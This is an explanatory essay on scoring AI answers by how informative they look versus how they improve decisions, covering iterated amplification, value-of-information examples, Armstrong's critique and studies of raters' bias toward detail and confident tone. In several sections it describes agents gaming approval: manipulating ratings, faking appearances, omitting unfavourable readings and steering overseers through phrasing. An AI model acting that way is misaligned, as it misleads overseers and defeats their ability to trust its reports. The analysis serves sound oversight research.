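# Judging an Answer's Informativeness by Its Looks or by Its Effect on Decisions

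## How an agent is trained on an overseer's judgments

Most useful tasks have no automatic test of success, so developers often train AI systems on human judgment. The system, or *agent*, produces an answer, a person reads and scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to produce the kinds of answer that score well more often. This score is called the *reward*. The *overseer* is the person, or the person together with AI assistants, whose judgments train the agent and who uses its answers.

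An overseer can score an answer meant to inform her by how informative it looks or by its effect on decisions. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk from Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can hand hard questions to experts and machines, gives an everyday example. Someone who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert tells her that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another tells her that over ten years the operation will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. She cannot tell which of them is right, and in the example the experts care only about the score she gives them.

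A *judgment score* is the rating she gives a reply after reading it, based on how informative it seems. An *effect score* is how much the reply improves her decision, compared with the one she would have made without it. Decision theorists call the expected size of that improvement the value of information. A reply that lists fourteen risks, with percentages, in the voice of a surgeon may earn a high judgment score without changing her choice. A single line telling her that her corneas are too thin for the operation may look slight but be enough for her to decide. Detail and a confident voice are *marks*, visible features that often accompany informative answers but that a writer can produce without informing anybody.

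The effect score is hard to collect because, as Ought pointed out, the outcome of a decision can take years to appear and can be hard to interpret even then. Whoever pays the expert has to judge the answer by looking at it, and at the arguments for and against it, long before the outcome is known.

### Tasks that nobody can score directly

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by the source of their training signal. A program can work out who won a game of Go. A person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But no single person can understand enough to judge an economic policy, the defence of a large computer network or the design of a city's transit system. The transit system's results would eventually show how good the design was, but each new piece of data would take ten years to obtain.

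Developers who face such a task usually reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims at it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may track long-term benefit to society fairly well. But an agent that maximizes reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The judgment score is a similar proxy, because the developer wants the overseer to be informed but the score measures her impression that an answer informed her.

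### Iterated amplification, step by step

The 2018 paper proposed a way to build a training signal for tasks of this size without an external measure of success. *Iterated amplification* starts from a person and an agent that is not yet good at anything, and repeats one cycle:

1. The person takes a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help her.
2. A copy of the current agent answers the subquestion. She reads the subanswer and writes the next subquestion, up to a fixed number.
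3. She combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gives that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

The improved agent then takes over the helpers' role, and the cycle repeats. The person working with several copies of the agent is called the *amplified overseer*, which is slow and comparatively capable. The fast model produced in step 4 is called the *distilled agent*.

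At first the agent answers at random, its subanswers are useless, and the person answers only what she could have answered alone. The agent learns to give those simple answers, which she can then use to answer slightly harder questions. The agent learns these answers too, and the process repeats, with the team always doing modestly better than the agent alone. The team need not be efficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the agent still has something to learn from them. In the best case the final agent approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would have answered, although it may reach its answers differently, because training discards the decomposition.

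One of the paper's five test tasks shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The agent receives a rule σ that shuffles 64 items and has to say where an item x ends up after the rule has been applied many times. Because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), the team can split the question into two subquestions that each cover half as many shuffles. If the agent can handle eight shuffles, the team can therefore handle sixteen. The second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, so the team must ask them in order, and an error in the first carries through to the final answer.

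On all five tasks the agent learned almost as quickly as a comparison model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task of how to split up a question, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-written algorithm played the person's part, and Christiano and colleagues stated that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real questions. The experiments also could not test whether a confident tone would mislead the overseer, because the algorithm only looks up shuffled items.

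In an example from the paper's appendix, a person compares two transit designs by asking about their usefulness, cost and risks. Each of these questions has further subquestions, such as how often the system would be out of service. She then has to weigh the subanswers against each other, which takes value judgments as well as facts. Somebody uses every subanswer to produce a later answer, and a true subanswer may still not help them, so it is natural to ask whether it was informative. Nobody has to ask this in the 2018 scheme, where the notion of a good answer stays implicit in how the person combines the subanswers. The question becomes explicit when somebody has to give an answer a numerical score, as one of the two methods for carrying out step 4 requires.

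### Copying the overseer or winning her approval

Hubinger (2020) named the two methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. *Imitative amplification* trains the agent to reproduce the amplified overseer's answers. *Approval-based amplification* has the amplified overseer judge the agent's own answers and trains the agent by reinforcement learning to maximize her approval. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would instead train the agent to maximize a reward learned from the amplified overseer. Ought worked on a method of the second kind called *factored evaluation*. A judge who cannot assess two rival answers directly asks subquestions until she can choose between them, and her choice is the reward.

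Training an agent on the overseer's approval directly rewards how its answers look. If confident framing raises her opinion of an answer at all, the agent gains by adding it, whatever the answer contains. Under imitation, the agent gains from confident framing only if the amplified overseer's own answers have it, because training measures only how closely the agent's answers match hers. If she writes long, assured reports, the agent will too, but training doesn't push it to sound more assured than she does.

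Hubinger made a serious case for approval. Judging work is generally easier than producing it, so an overseer may recognize a good idea that neither she nor her helpers would have come up with. Imitation can never reward such an idea. Her verdict may also carry more information per answer than an automatic measure of similarity, which would make training more efficient. And an agent that learns to give her helpful information could make her a better overseer in the next round.

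He weighed this against the possibility that the agent learns to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. People will notice if such ideas fail quickly in use, but if they take a long time to fail, approval-based training will look better than it is until they do. The maxim that judging is easier than producing does not rule this out, because it rests on experience with work whose makers were mostly trying to do it well, whereas approval training selects for answers that please one particular judge. The informed oversight problem is how that judge can evaluate an agent that knows things she does not.

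Hubinger also noted a hybrid in a footnote, in which the overseer decides what she would have answered before she sees the agent's answer, then bases her approval on how close the two are. In the limit, this is equivalent to imitation. It removes the reward for sounding persuasive, but also the chance of rewarding an idea she would not have had.

### Christiano's reasons for not relying on imitation alone

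An answer's looks matter much less under imitation, but Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, did not stop there. He explained why in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control. He granted that an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it is attractive because it seems never to do anything the user would not do. But he objected that machines and people have different abilities, and that when a machine cannot match a person exactly, its closest match may be a bad one.

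His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a human. The human stacks the blocks in about three seconds in 95 per cent of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the human does. The human never stacks slowly, so a robot that does so never matches the human's behaviour, while one that always knocks the pile over matches it in 5 per cent of trials. By several natural measures of similarity, the best available imitation is therefore a robot that always fails, even though everyone would prefer one that stacks the blocks slowly.

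The example also applies to written answers, though Christiano did not make this comparison. An agent too weak to reproduce the calculation behind an expert's estimate may still reproduce the expert's tone, layout and decimal places. Imitation gives the agent no reason to exaggerate these features, but its answers may contain little else.

Christiano fell back on maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He called this the only approach that was really understood at the time, but he remained interested in repairing imitation because maximization has its own problems. A companion post, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, described approval as suited to weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation as suited to very powerful ones, which can copy a human. Practical systems fit neither description well, because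 they may be strong enough in some respects to manipulate a user but too weak in others to imitate her.

In that post's compromise, the human does the task in a way the machine can copy. In the block example, the human would slow down. A second AI system tries to tell the human's work from the machine's, while the human and the machine each try to pass for the other, though the human must still complete the task properly. No one scores an answer for being impressive. However, the machine can learn only what both it and the human can do, and the human has to work out how to do the task within the machine's limits.

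Christiano's doubts about imitation in these posts concern its usefulness more than its danger. Arbital's *How common is imitation?* said that such methods may simply stop working as they are scaled up, and that developers will then replace them or add to them. Other writers have argued that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could itself threaten humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examined six such arguments, including one that they traced to Christiano in 2016, and held that all of them are wrong. If they are right, imitation deserves more use wherever it works, though it does not work in cases like that of the robot that always fails.

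### What became of the proposals

These ideas originated in proposals from 2016 to 2019, which are a poor guide to how developers train models now. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms for extending human judgment with AI, along with AI critics and debates between AI systems. The 2018 experiments did not settle which tasks can usefully be split up, and the paper describes that question as open.

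The terms "distillation" and "amplification" are also used for methods that differ from Christiano's scheme. *SAGE-32B* (2026) reports a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a model learns to operate software tools from five million synthetic task records, with a larger DeepSeek model as the teacher. No person coordinates a team of copies in this pipeline, and the teacher is stronger than the pupil from the start, whereas Christiano's scheme was meant for cases where no stronger teacher exists.

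A single training run now often uses copying and reward one after the other, though the early proposals treated them as alternatives. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, trains a language model to answer questions about its own behaviour as an assistant, first by supervised learning from accurate answers and then by reinforcement learning. In both stages, on-policy distillation keeps the assistant's behaviour close to what it was before. The reinforcement stage uses tasks whose answers the developers can check against what the assistant does, so a wrong prediction earns no extra reward for being well worded. The patient with the two experts has nothing comparable to check their replies against when she must choose, so she can immediately rate only how informative each reply seemed.

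## What it means for an answer to inform

Whether an answer informs someone depends on what she has to decide. The remark about thin corneas settles the matter for the patient considering laser surgery, but it doesn't help her choose frames for her next glasses. Decision theorists therefore measure an answer's value against a particular choice with particular payoffs.

The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard set out this measure in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was reacting to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probability alone. If losing all your assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard argued that no theory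 based only on probability could describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because it leaves out the consequences.

### The value of an answer to a decision

Write *a* for a choice, *s* for the true state of things, *u(a, s)* for the payoff, and *m* for the answer the overseer receives. The *value of information* is then

E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | m) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, s))

The first term is the average payoff she expects if she makes the best choice after receiving an answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. The second term is the payoff she expects from the best choice she can make using only what she already knows.

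Suppose the overseer looks after a bridge, and one of its bearings has a 0.3 chance of being defective. A repair costs 20 whether or not the bearing needs it, and an unrepaired defect costs 100. Leaving the bearing alone has an expected cost of 30, so without further advice she repairs it and loses 20. She should repair whenever the chance of a defect is above 0.2, the point at which repairing the bearing and leaving it alone have the same expected cost.

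An agent now offers a one-word answer, "defective" or "sound", which is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is a defect. By Bayes' rule, "defective" raises the chance of a defect from 0.30 to about 0.79 and "sound" lowers it to about 0.05, so she repairs only if the answer is "defective".

| True state | Answer | Probability | Her choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | "defective" | 0.27 | repair | 20 |
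| Defective | "sound" | 0.03 | leave | 100 |
| Sound | "defective" | 0.07 | repair | 20 |
| Sound | "sound" | 0.63 | leave | 0 |

Her expected loss falls from 20 to 9.8, so the answer is worth 10.2. With an infallible answer, she would pay only to repair real defects. Her expected loss would then be 6, making that answer worth 14. Howard called such an answer clairvoyance and used its value as an upper limit on the value of any real inquiry, so no inspection report can be worth more than 14 to her in this decision.

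Now suppose the agent instead sends twelve confident pages on the history of bridge bearings, and would have sent the same pages whatever condition this bearing was in. If she ignores them, they are worth 0. If they reassure her so much that she leaves the bearing alone, her expected loss rises from 20 to 30, so they are worth −10.

The formula can never give a negative number, because it assumes that the overseer makes the best possible choice after every answer, and she can always ignore what she reads. To value an answer for a real overseer, the formula has to use the choice she actually makes. The *substance* of an answer is the part that would improve the decision of an overseer who used it well. The twelve pages have no substance, and a negative value can come only from how she uses them.

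Howard's own example shows that the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of removing it. A company bids for a contract. Its cost could be anything between 0 and 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything between 0 and 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to that profit, but learning the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96. The rivals' bid has a range only twice as wide, but learning it is worth 27 times as much, because a company that knows it can decide whether to win. Knowing both quantities adds 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains together. So the value of one statement in an answer can depend on the others, and an overseer who values each sentence separately may get the wrong total.

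### The value of an answer to a prediction

An overseer often wants to understand a situation before she knows what she will have to decide. In that case, she can state a probability before and after reading the answer, and compare how well the two forecasts did once the truth is known. The comparison needs a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring forecasts that gives her the best expected score when she states what she really believes.

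The most familiar one is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what turned out to be true. If the bearing is defective, an answer that raises her probability of a defect from 0.30 to 0.79 raises her score by ln(0.79/0.30), or about 0.97 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while an answer that lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers her score by about 1.10 nats.

If she believes that a defect has probability *q* and states probability *x*, her expected score is q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x). This is highest at x = q, so the rule is proper. A simpler rule, under which her score is the probability she gave to the true state, is not proper. If she thinks a defect is more likely than not, she maximizes her expected score by stating a probability of 1, so the rule rewards her for claiming more certainty than she has.

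The agent's one-word answer raises her log score by about 0.32 nats on average, but it can lower her score in individual cases. If the bearing is sound and the agent calls it defective, her score falls by about 1.22 nats, even though it was reasonable to believe an agent with that record.

The two ways of valuing an answer disagree about the reply "defective". Her forecast gains 0.97 nats from it if the defect is real, but her decision gains nothing, since she was going to repair the bearing anyway. The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, worked out how such measures are related. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. For news that moves a person from belief *q* to belief *p*, that value is

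v(p, q) = Eₚ[u(best choice at p)] − Eₚ[u(best choice at q)]

This compares her new choice with her old one, using her new belief to judge both. When there are two options and a cutoff between them, the news is worth nothing if her belief stays on the same side of the cutoff. If her belief crosses it, the value is proportional to the distance between the cutoff and her new belief. In the bridge example, hearing "defective" is worth 0 and hearing "sound" is worth about 15.5. She hears "sound" 66 per cent of the time, so the average is again 10.2.

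The log score also corresponds to a decision problem, that of choosing which probability to state. Frankel and Kamenica showed that when there are only two possible states, every decision problem is equivalent to a weighted collection of cutoff problems. Weighting all cutoffs equally gives the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome. The log score puts more weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1. So the 0.97 nats reflect the reply's value for decisions other than this repair. The reply made no difference to the repair, but an official who would close the bridge to lorries if the chance of a defect exceeded 0.5 would act on it.

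Frankel and Kamenica's main theorem says that a measure is valid exactly when news that leaves belief unchanged has zero value, no piece of news has a negative value, and the order in which two pieces of news arrive doesn't change their expected total. The last condition rules out a natural measure, how far an answer moves the reader's belief. Telling the overseer whether the bearing is defective moves her probability by 0.42 on average. Giving her the 90 per cent answer first and then the truth moves it by about 0.50 in total, although she ends up knowing the same thing. An agent rewarded for distance moved could therefore get more reward by releasing what it knows in instalments. Frankel and Kamenica also proved that, among payment schemes that never charge the seller of information and pay nothing for an unchanged belief, the valid measures are the only ones that never give the seller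 a reason to delay.

Reduction in uncertainty is also a misleading measure of how informative a single reply is. If someone thinks a bearing has a 0.05 chance of being defective, and then learns of a crack that raises the chance to 0.40, she becomes less sure of the bearing's state. But she now repairs it, which lowers her expected loss from 40 to 20.

### When the reader draws the wrong conclusion

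Frankel and Kamenica's formula assumes that the reader has updated correctly. Suppose the twelve irrelevant pages move the overseer's belief from 0.30 to 0.10. By her new belief, leaving the bearing has an expected cost of 10 and repairing it costs 20, so she thinks the pages have saved her 10. But the pages contained no evidence, so the chance of a defect is still 0.30. Leaving the bearing therefore has an expected cost of 30, which is 10 more than repairing it. Even an overseer who knows decision theory and rates the pages sincerely will base her judgment score on a gain of 10. An effect score would average −10 over many such cases.

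The same difference affects the useful one-word answer. If the overseer pays according to her own updated belief, "sound" earns 15.5 and "defective" earns nothing, whatever the state of the bearing. As long as she keeps trusting the agent, it earns most by always saying "sound". The result about payment schemes does not cover this case, because Frankel and Kamenica assumed that the seller provides explicit, verifiable information. If she instead pays according to what happens to the bridge, "sound" earns 20 when it is true and −80 when it is false. An agent that puts the chance of a defect at 0.79 would then expect to lose about 59 by saying "sound".

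### Answers that are better for every decision

All these figures depend on the costs of repair and failure. The statistician David Blackwell studied how far one can compare sources of information without knowing any payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), an experiment is any procedure whose results have different probabilities in different states, so an agent's way of answering questions counts as one. Using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can achieve with the first any expected losses she can achieve with the second.

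Blackwell connected this with a condition that is easier to check. The first experiment is more informative if someone who has only its results can imitate the second by adding noise to them. He proved the converse for problems with two possible states in 1951, and for the general case in 1953.

An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time in either state is worse than the 90 per cent agent for any decision about the bearing, because anyone can imitate it by randomly reversing one in eight of the better agent's answers. With the costs given above, its answer is worth 6.4, compared with 10.2 for the better agent's. Other costs would change both figures but could never put the 80 per cent agent ahead.

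Most pairs have no such ranking. Suppose one inspector catches every defect but also flags half of the sound bearings as defective, while another flags no sound bearings but misses half of the defects. With a repair cost of 20, the first inspector's advice is worth 7 and the second's is worth 2. If the repair cost rises to 60, the overseer's best choice without advice is to leave the bearing. The first inspector's alarms are then too unreliable to justify a repair, so that advice is worth 0, while the second's is worth 6. Which inspector is more informative therefore depends on the cost of a repair. Any single number for an answer's informativeness across all its possible uses contains a judgment about which uses matter.

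For an ideal reader, a longer report that contains everything in a shorter one is never less informative in Blackwell's sense, because the reader can ignore the rest. But the overseer who decided against a repair because of the twelve-page answer would have been better off with the one-word answer.

### True, new and persuasive answers

An answer can be true, surprising or convincing without being informative. These qualities usually go with informing, and people often call an answer informative because it has one of them.

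A truth that the overseer already knows does not change her belief, so it has no value by either measure. New information can also have no value. The bearing's serial number may be new to her, and it is very surprising in Shannon's sense because it is one of millions of possible numbers, but it has no value unless serial numbers are related to defects. Even news about the bearing's condition may not change her decision. A reading that lowers the chance of a defect from 0.30 to 0.25 is relevant to her question, but she will still repair the bearing.

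True statements can also do harm. Suppose an inspector took ten readings of a bearing, nine of them normal and one showing a crack, and the agent correctly reports the nine but omits the tenth. If the person deciding on the repair takes the nine for the whole record, she may put the chance of a defect at 0.10 and leave the bearing. If the chance given all ten readings is 0.6, her expected loss is 60, which is 40 more than the 20 a repair would have cost. Nine good readings would reassure her less if she knew that the agent drops bad ones. Howard noted that his method also covers imperfect sources, including incompetent or dishonest ones, but to apply it she has to know how the source behaves. What she can infer from an answer depends on how likely the agent was to give it in each state, and she cannot learn that from the words.

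A false answer may lead to the right choice. Suppose the agent tells her, falsely, that contractors replaced the bearing last year. The bearing happens to be sound, so she leaves it alone and saves 20. Judged by this one outcome, the falsehood informed her, but the value of information is an expectation, and one good result is weak evidence about it. If the agent tells the same story about every bearing, it will save her 20 in seven cases out of ten and cost her an extra 80 in the other three, an average loss of 10. An agent that told the story only about sound bearings would be worth the full 14 for this decision, but she would still be wrong about the bearing's age, which would hurt her when she planned the next replacement.

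The reply "defective" is again an example of a confirmation that changes her confidence but no decision. It is worth 0 to the repair and, if the defect is real, 0.97 nats to the forecast. Asking the question was still worthwhile, because the answer could have been "sound". An answer persuades her if it moves her belief or choice in the direction it supports, and its value depends on whether that direction was right.

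### Armstrong's objection

All of this assumes that the overseer's payoffs stay the same while she reads. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), a critique of Christiano's scheme, Stuart Armstrong denied that we can assume this. He compared a late stage of iterated amplification to a king with all-seeing ministers. The person at the top has to decide on long-term policies far beyond her understanding, and relies on copies of the agent to summarize the facts and predict the results. The copies can push her towards any decision by how they phrase their summaries.

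Armstrong thinks that asking the copies for accurate, informative summaries does not solve the problem, because this is "not a clear and fundamental category". People can easily be manipulated with strict truths. Human preferences are also incomplete, contradictory and open to manipulation, so every way of summarizing a question may change what the person wants. A bias shared by all the copies would be enough to cause the problem, even if they did not conspire.

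The obvious reply is that the category becomes clear once someone fixes the decision and the payoffs. The one-word answer about the bearing then has a definite value, 10.2. The reply also covers manipulation by true statements, at least as a matter of definition, because the report of nine good readings out of ten is worth −40 however accurate each reading is.

The reply is weaker against the argument about preferences. Suppose that a repair would close the bridge and cut off a village. The overseer knows this but has given it little weight. A summary that emphasizes the village but adds no facts leads her to count the repair as a loss of 40. The chance of a defect is still 0.3, so she now prefers to leave the bearing. The summary has made her 10 worse off by her earlier payoffs and 10 better off by her later ones. Her beliefs about the bearing were correct throughout, so better evidence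 would not settle which figure to use.

One could record her payoffs in advance and judge every answer by them. That would stop an agent from earning reward by changing what she wants, but it would also penalize an agent for telling her that the village's only ambulance route crosses the bridge, which she would certainly want to know. The remedy is to record how much she cares about outcomes, such as money spent and hours without an ambulance, and to treat the cost of a repair as one more thing she can be wrong about. But Armstrong's argument applies to these deeper weights too. People do not have a complete set of them. They settle conflicts between their values as they go, and he pointed out that a value may be left out because the person did not think of it at the crucial moment.

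A commenter on the post said that Christiano's scheme does not need a full account of the overseer's values, because it aims to produce agents that try to be helpful and keep her in control. Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly failed to make a strong version of that idea work, and that it would not remove the inconsistency in what people want.

Much of the definition survives his objection. An answer that changes only the overseer's beliefs, and changes them correctly, never has negative value, whatever the payoffs. The 90 per cent answer is worth 10.2 if a repair costs 20 and 13.4 if it costs 40, and it has some value at any repair cost between about 5 and 79. One can call it informative without deciding how much she ought to care about the village, and it still ranks above the 80 per cent answer in Blackwell's ordering. But there is no neutral way to compare two answers that would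 leave her wanting different things. Even if every summary shifts her wants a little, as Armstrong suspected, they could shift a lot in the bridge example before the useful answer stopped being useful. There is no such margin for the long-term policies his king is considering, because that choice may depend mostly on what the king comes to want.

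## The marks that readers take for informativeness: detail, confidence and novelty

An overseer who rates an inspection report on a bearing before anyone knows the bearing's true condition has to rely largely on marks such as detail and a confident tone. These marks are a good guide as long as they are hard to produce without the knowledge they usually indicate. An engineer who gives the length and position of a crack has probably measured it, but a language model can describe a nonexistent crack just as precisely.

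Researchers have two ways of testing whether readers give too much credit to detail, confidence or novelty. Some rewrite an answer to have more of one feature, keep the rest as constant as they can, and see whether the rating changes. This isolates the feature, but the rewrite nearly always alters the content a little. Others compare ratings with something the raters could not see, such as the correct answer or the result of carrying out a proposal. This can show that raters were wrong, but it may not show what misled them.

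The kind of rater also matters, because a bias in one kind may be weak or absent in another. Some studies test people. Others test *reward models*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use in place of people to score an agent. Still others use a general-purpose language model as the judge.

### Detail

A detailed answer contains many particulars, such as figures, names, steps and reasons. Length, technical vocabulary and numbered lists make an answer look detailed, though they are not details themselves. Detailed answers are normally informative because someone who knows more has more to say, and because the reader could check every particular. An explanation may also let them find the mistake in a wrong answer.

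Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether longer explanations help people judge if a language model's answer is right. They showed 179 people questions with a model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

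Participants were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the briefest version, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had given the right one the higher probability 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with no explanation. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

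Most of the participants knew little about the subjects, and an expert might have got more from the explanations. But an overseer is in their position whenever the agent knows more than she does. One question was what two carts have in common just after one runs into the other and sticks to it. The right answer is velocity. In a long explanation, GPT-3.5 first described velocity as a quantity with both speed and direction, which is true but rules nothing out. It later added that the carts have different masses, so their kinetic energies and momenta must differ, which eliminates all three other options. A reader who cannot tell which of these statements rules out the wrong options may find both equally reassuring.

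Supporting material from other sources can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with no help and others with retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Those with help were fairly confident even when they were wrong, with averages above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People were more confident with the retrieved passages than with the explanations alone, whether they were right or wrong.

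In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments with models' judgments on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to make it, for example, longer or heavier in jargon, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. These two rewrites formed the pair, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. The researchers tested five features, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

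The models were four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They picked the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5 per cent. Across all five features, they went against the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of pairs. On average, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to prefer the version with more (+0.36).

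Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. The vague answers in this study could look detailed because they replaced a few specific claims with many general ones. One specific answer about the benefits of exercise said that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version listed weight, body composition, health and well-being, which covers more topics but tells the reader almost nothing about any of them.

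The reward models may have learned these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers, people chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one used jargon. Earlier studies found a similar link between length and people's choices. The chosen answers may also have been better in other ways, but the data record only which answer people chose.

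Lists are a partial exception, because people also liked them in the controlled pairs, and reward models disagreed with people's judgements of them only about 15 per cent of the time. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues used people's preferences as the standard, so their results cannot show whether a list helps anyone decide.

People's mild dislike of padding in this study seems to conflict with the finding that longer explanations made people more confident. The most likely reason is that people can spot padding when they see two versions of an answer side by side, whereas participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues saw only one explanation for each question. Preferring an answer is also different from believing it. An overseer reading answers one at a time on an unfamiliar subject has no shorter version to compare them with.

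Some of the added length was new information. One lengthened answer about exercise specifies jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which the short answer does not, so a person or a model could have good reason to prefer it.

Technical language may have been a fair sign of accuracy in some models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed five models to answer either in technical language or in short, simple words. They checked the answers themselves and found factual errors in 18.6 per cent of the technical ones and 25 per cent of the simple ones. But they checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference comes to about four answers. In other tests, crowd workers gave higher ratings to longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. This pattern would be expected if raters reward added content and notice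 when it runs out.

### Confident framing

An answer can sound certain because it contains an explicit claim of certainty, has an authoritative tone or just lacks any sign of doubt. A person's confidence is a useful sign if they hedge when unsure and have something to lose by being wrong.

How language models word their answers carries some of the same information. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with instructions to say how sure they were or to explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53 per cent of the time and answers that expressed doubt 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Readers would have been right to trust the confident answers more, but nearly half of those answers were wrong.

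People trusted confident wording much more than that. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply about 90 per cent of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. They seem to have treated replies that expressed no doubt as confident.

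The data used to train reward models show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues examined human comparisons of paired texts that had been used to train an openly available reward model. People chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9 per cent more often than ones that emphasised certainty. In a test where the replies were only opening phrases such as "I think it's", the reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain wording, 0.82 to emphatic wording and −1.86 to hedged wording.

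Hedged answers are wrong more often, so a rater who prefers unhedged ones may simply be preferring accuracy. But a hedge is also useful in itself. In another of the experiments, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking up the answer. If hedged answers in this game were right 32 per cent of the time, as they were for the nine models, relying on one would lose 0.36 points on average. A hedge that made the participant look up the answer would therefore save 0.36 points on average. Deleting the hedge would remove that benefit without making the answer more accurate, yet the reward model's figures suggest that it would raise the answer's score.

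Unwarranted confidence can also worsen later decisions. When the wording matched the accuracy of the answers throughout a game of 50 rounds, participants made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. Another group of 25 saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the remaining rounds the wording was reliable again, but this group made the right choice only 86 per cent of the time.

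Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They instructed their five models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, asked crowd workers which answers contained errors, and checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out any in which the model refused to answer:

| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowd workers | Errors according to the researchers |
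|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most, even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' figures are rough, because they rest on about 50 to 60 answers for each style and the researchers knew what they were looking for. But the crowd workers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for authoritative answers, and at more than half of it for cautious answers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

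A confident tone was still some evidence that an answer was useful. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Models told to be cautious also refused 24 per cent of requests, compared with 3.5 per cent without that instruction. Over the whole experiment, answers that sounded more assertive received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell how much of this correlation came from the tone itself and how much from better answers sounding more assured.

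To separate tone from accuracy, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write confident, moderately confident and doubtful explanations for the same answers. People's confidence closely followed the wording. In the example of the two carts, a short, confident explanation gave the right answer, velocity, but wrongly claimed that collisions conserve velocity. Collisions conserve momentum, and the moving cart in the question loses a quarter of its speed. A reader who believed the explanation would get this question right but could get the next one about collisions wrong.

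The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the probability that the model gave to its answer. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, they did not choose correctly any more often. Across those experiments, they kept the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions. The hedges improved their predictions about the model, but without a better source, they could not use those predictions to improve their choices. In the trivia game, where players could look up the answer, the same kind of hedge would have earned them points.

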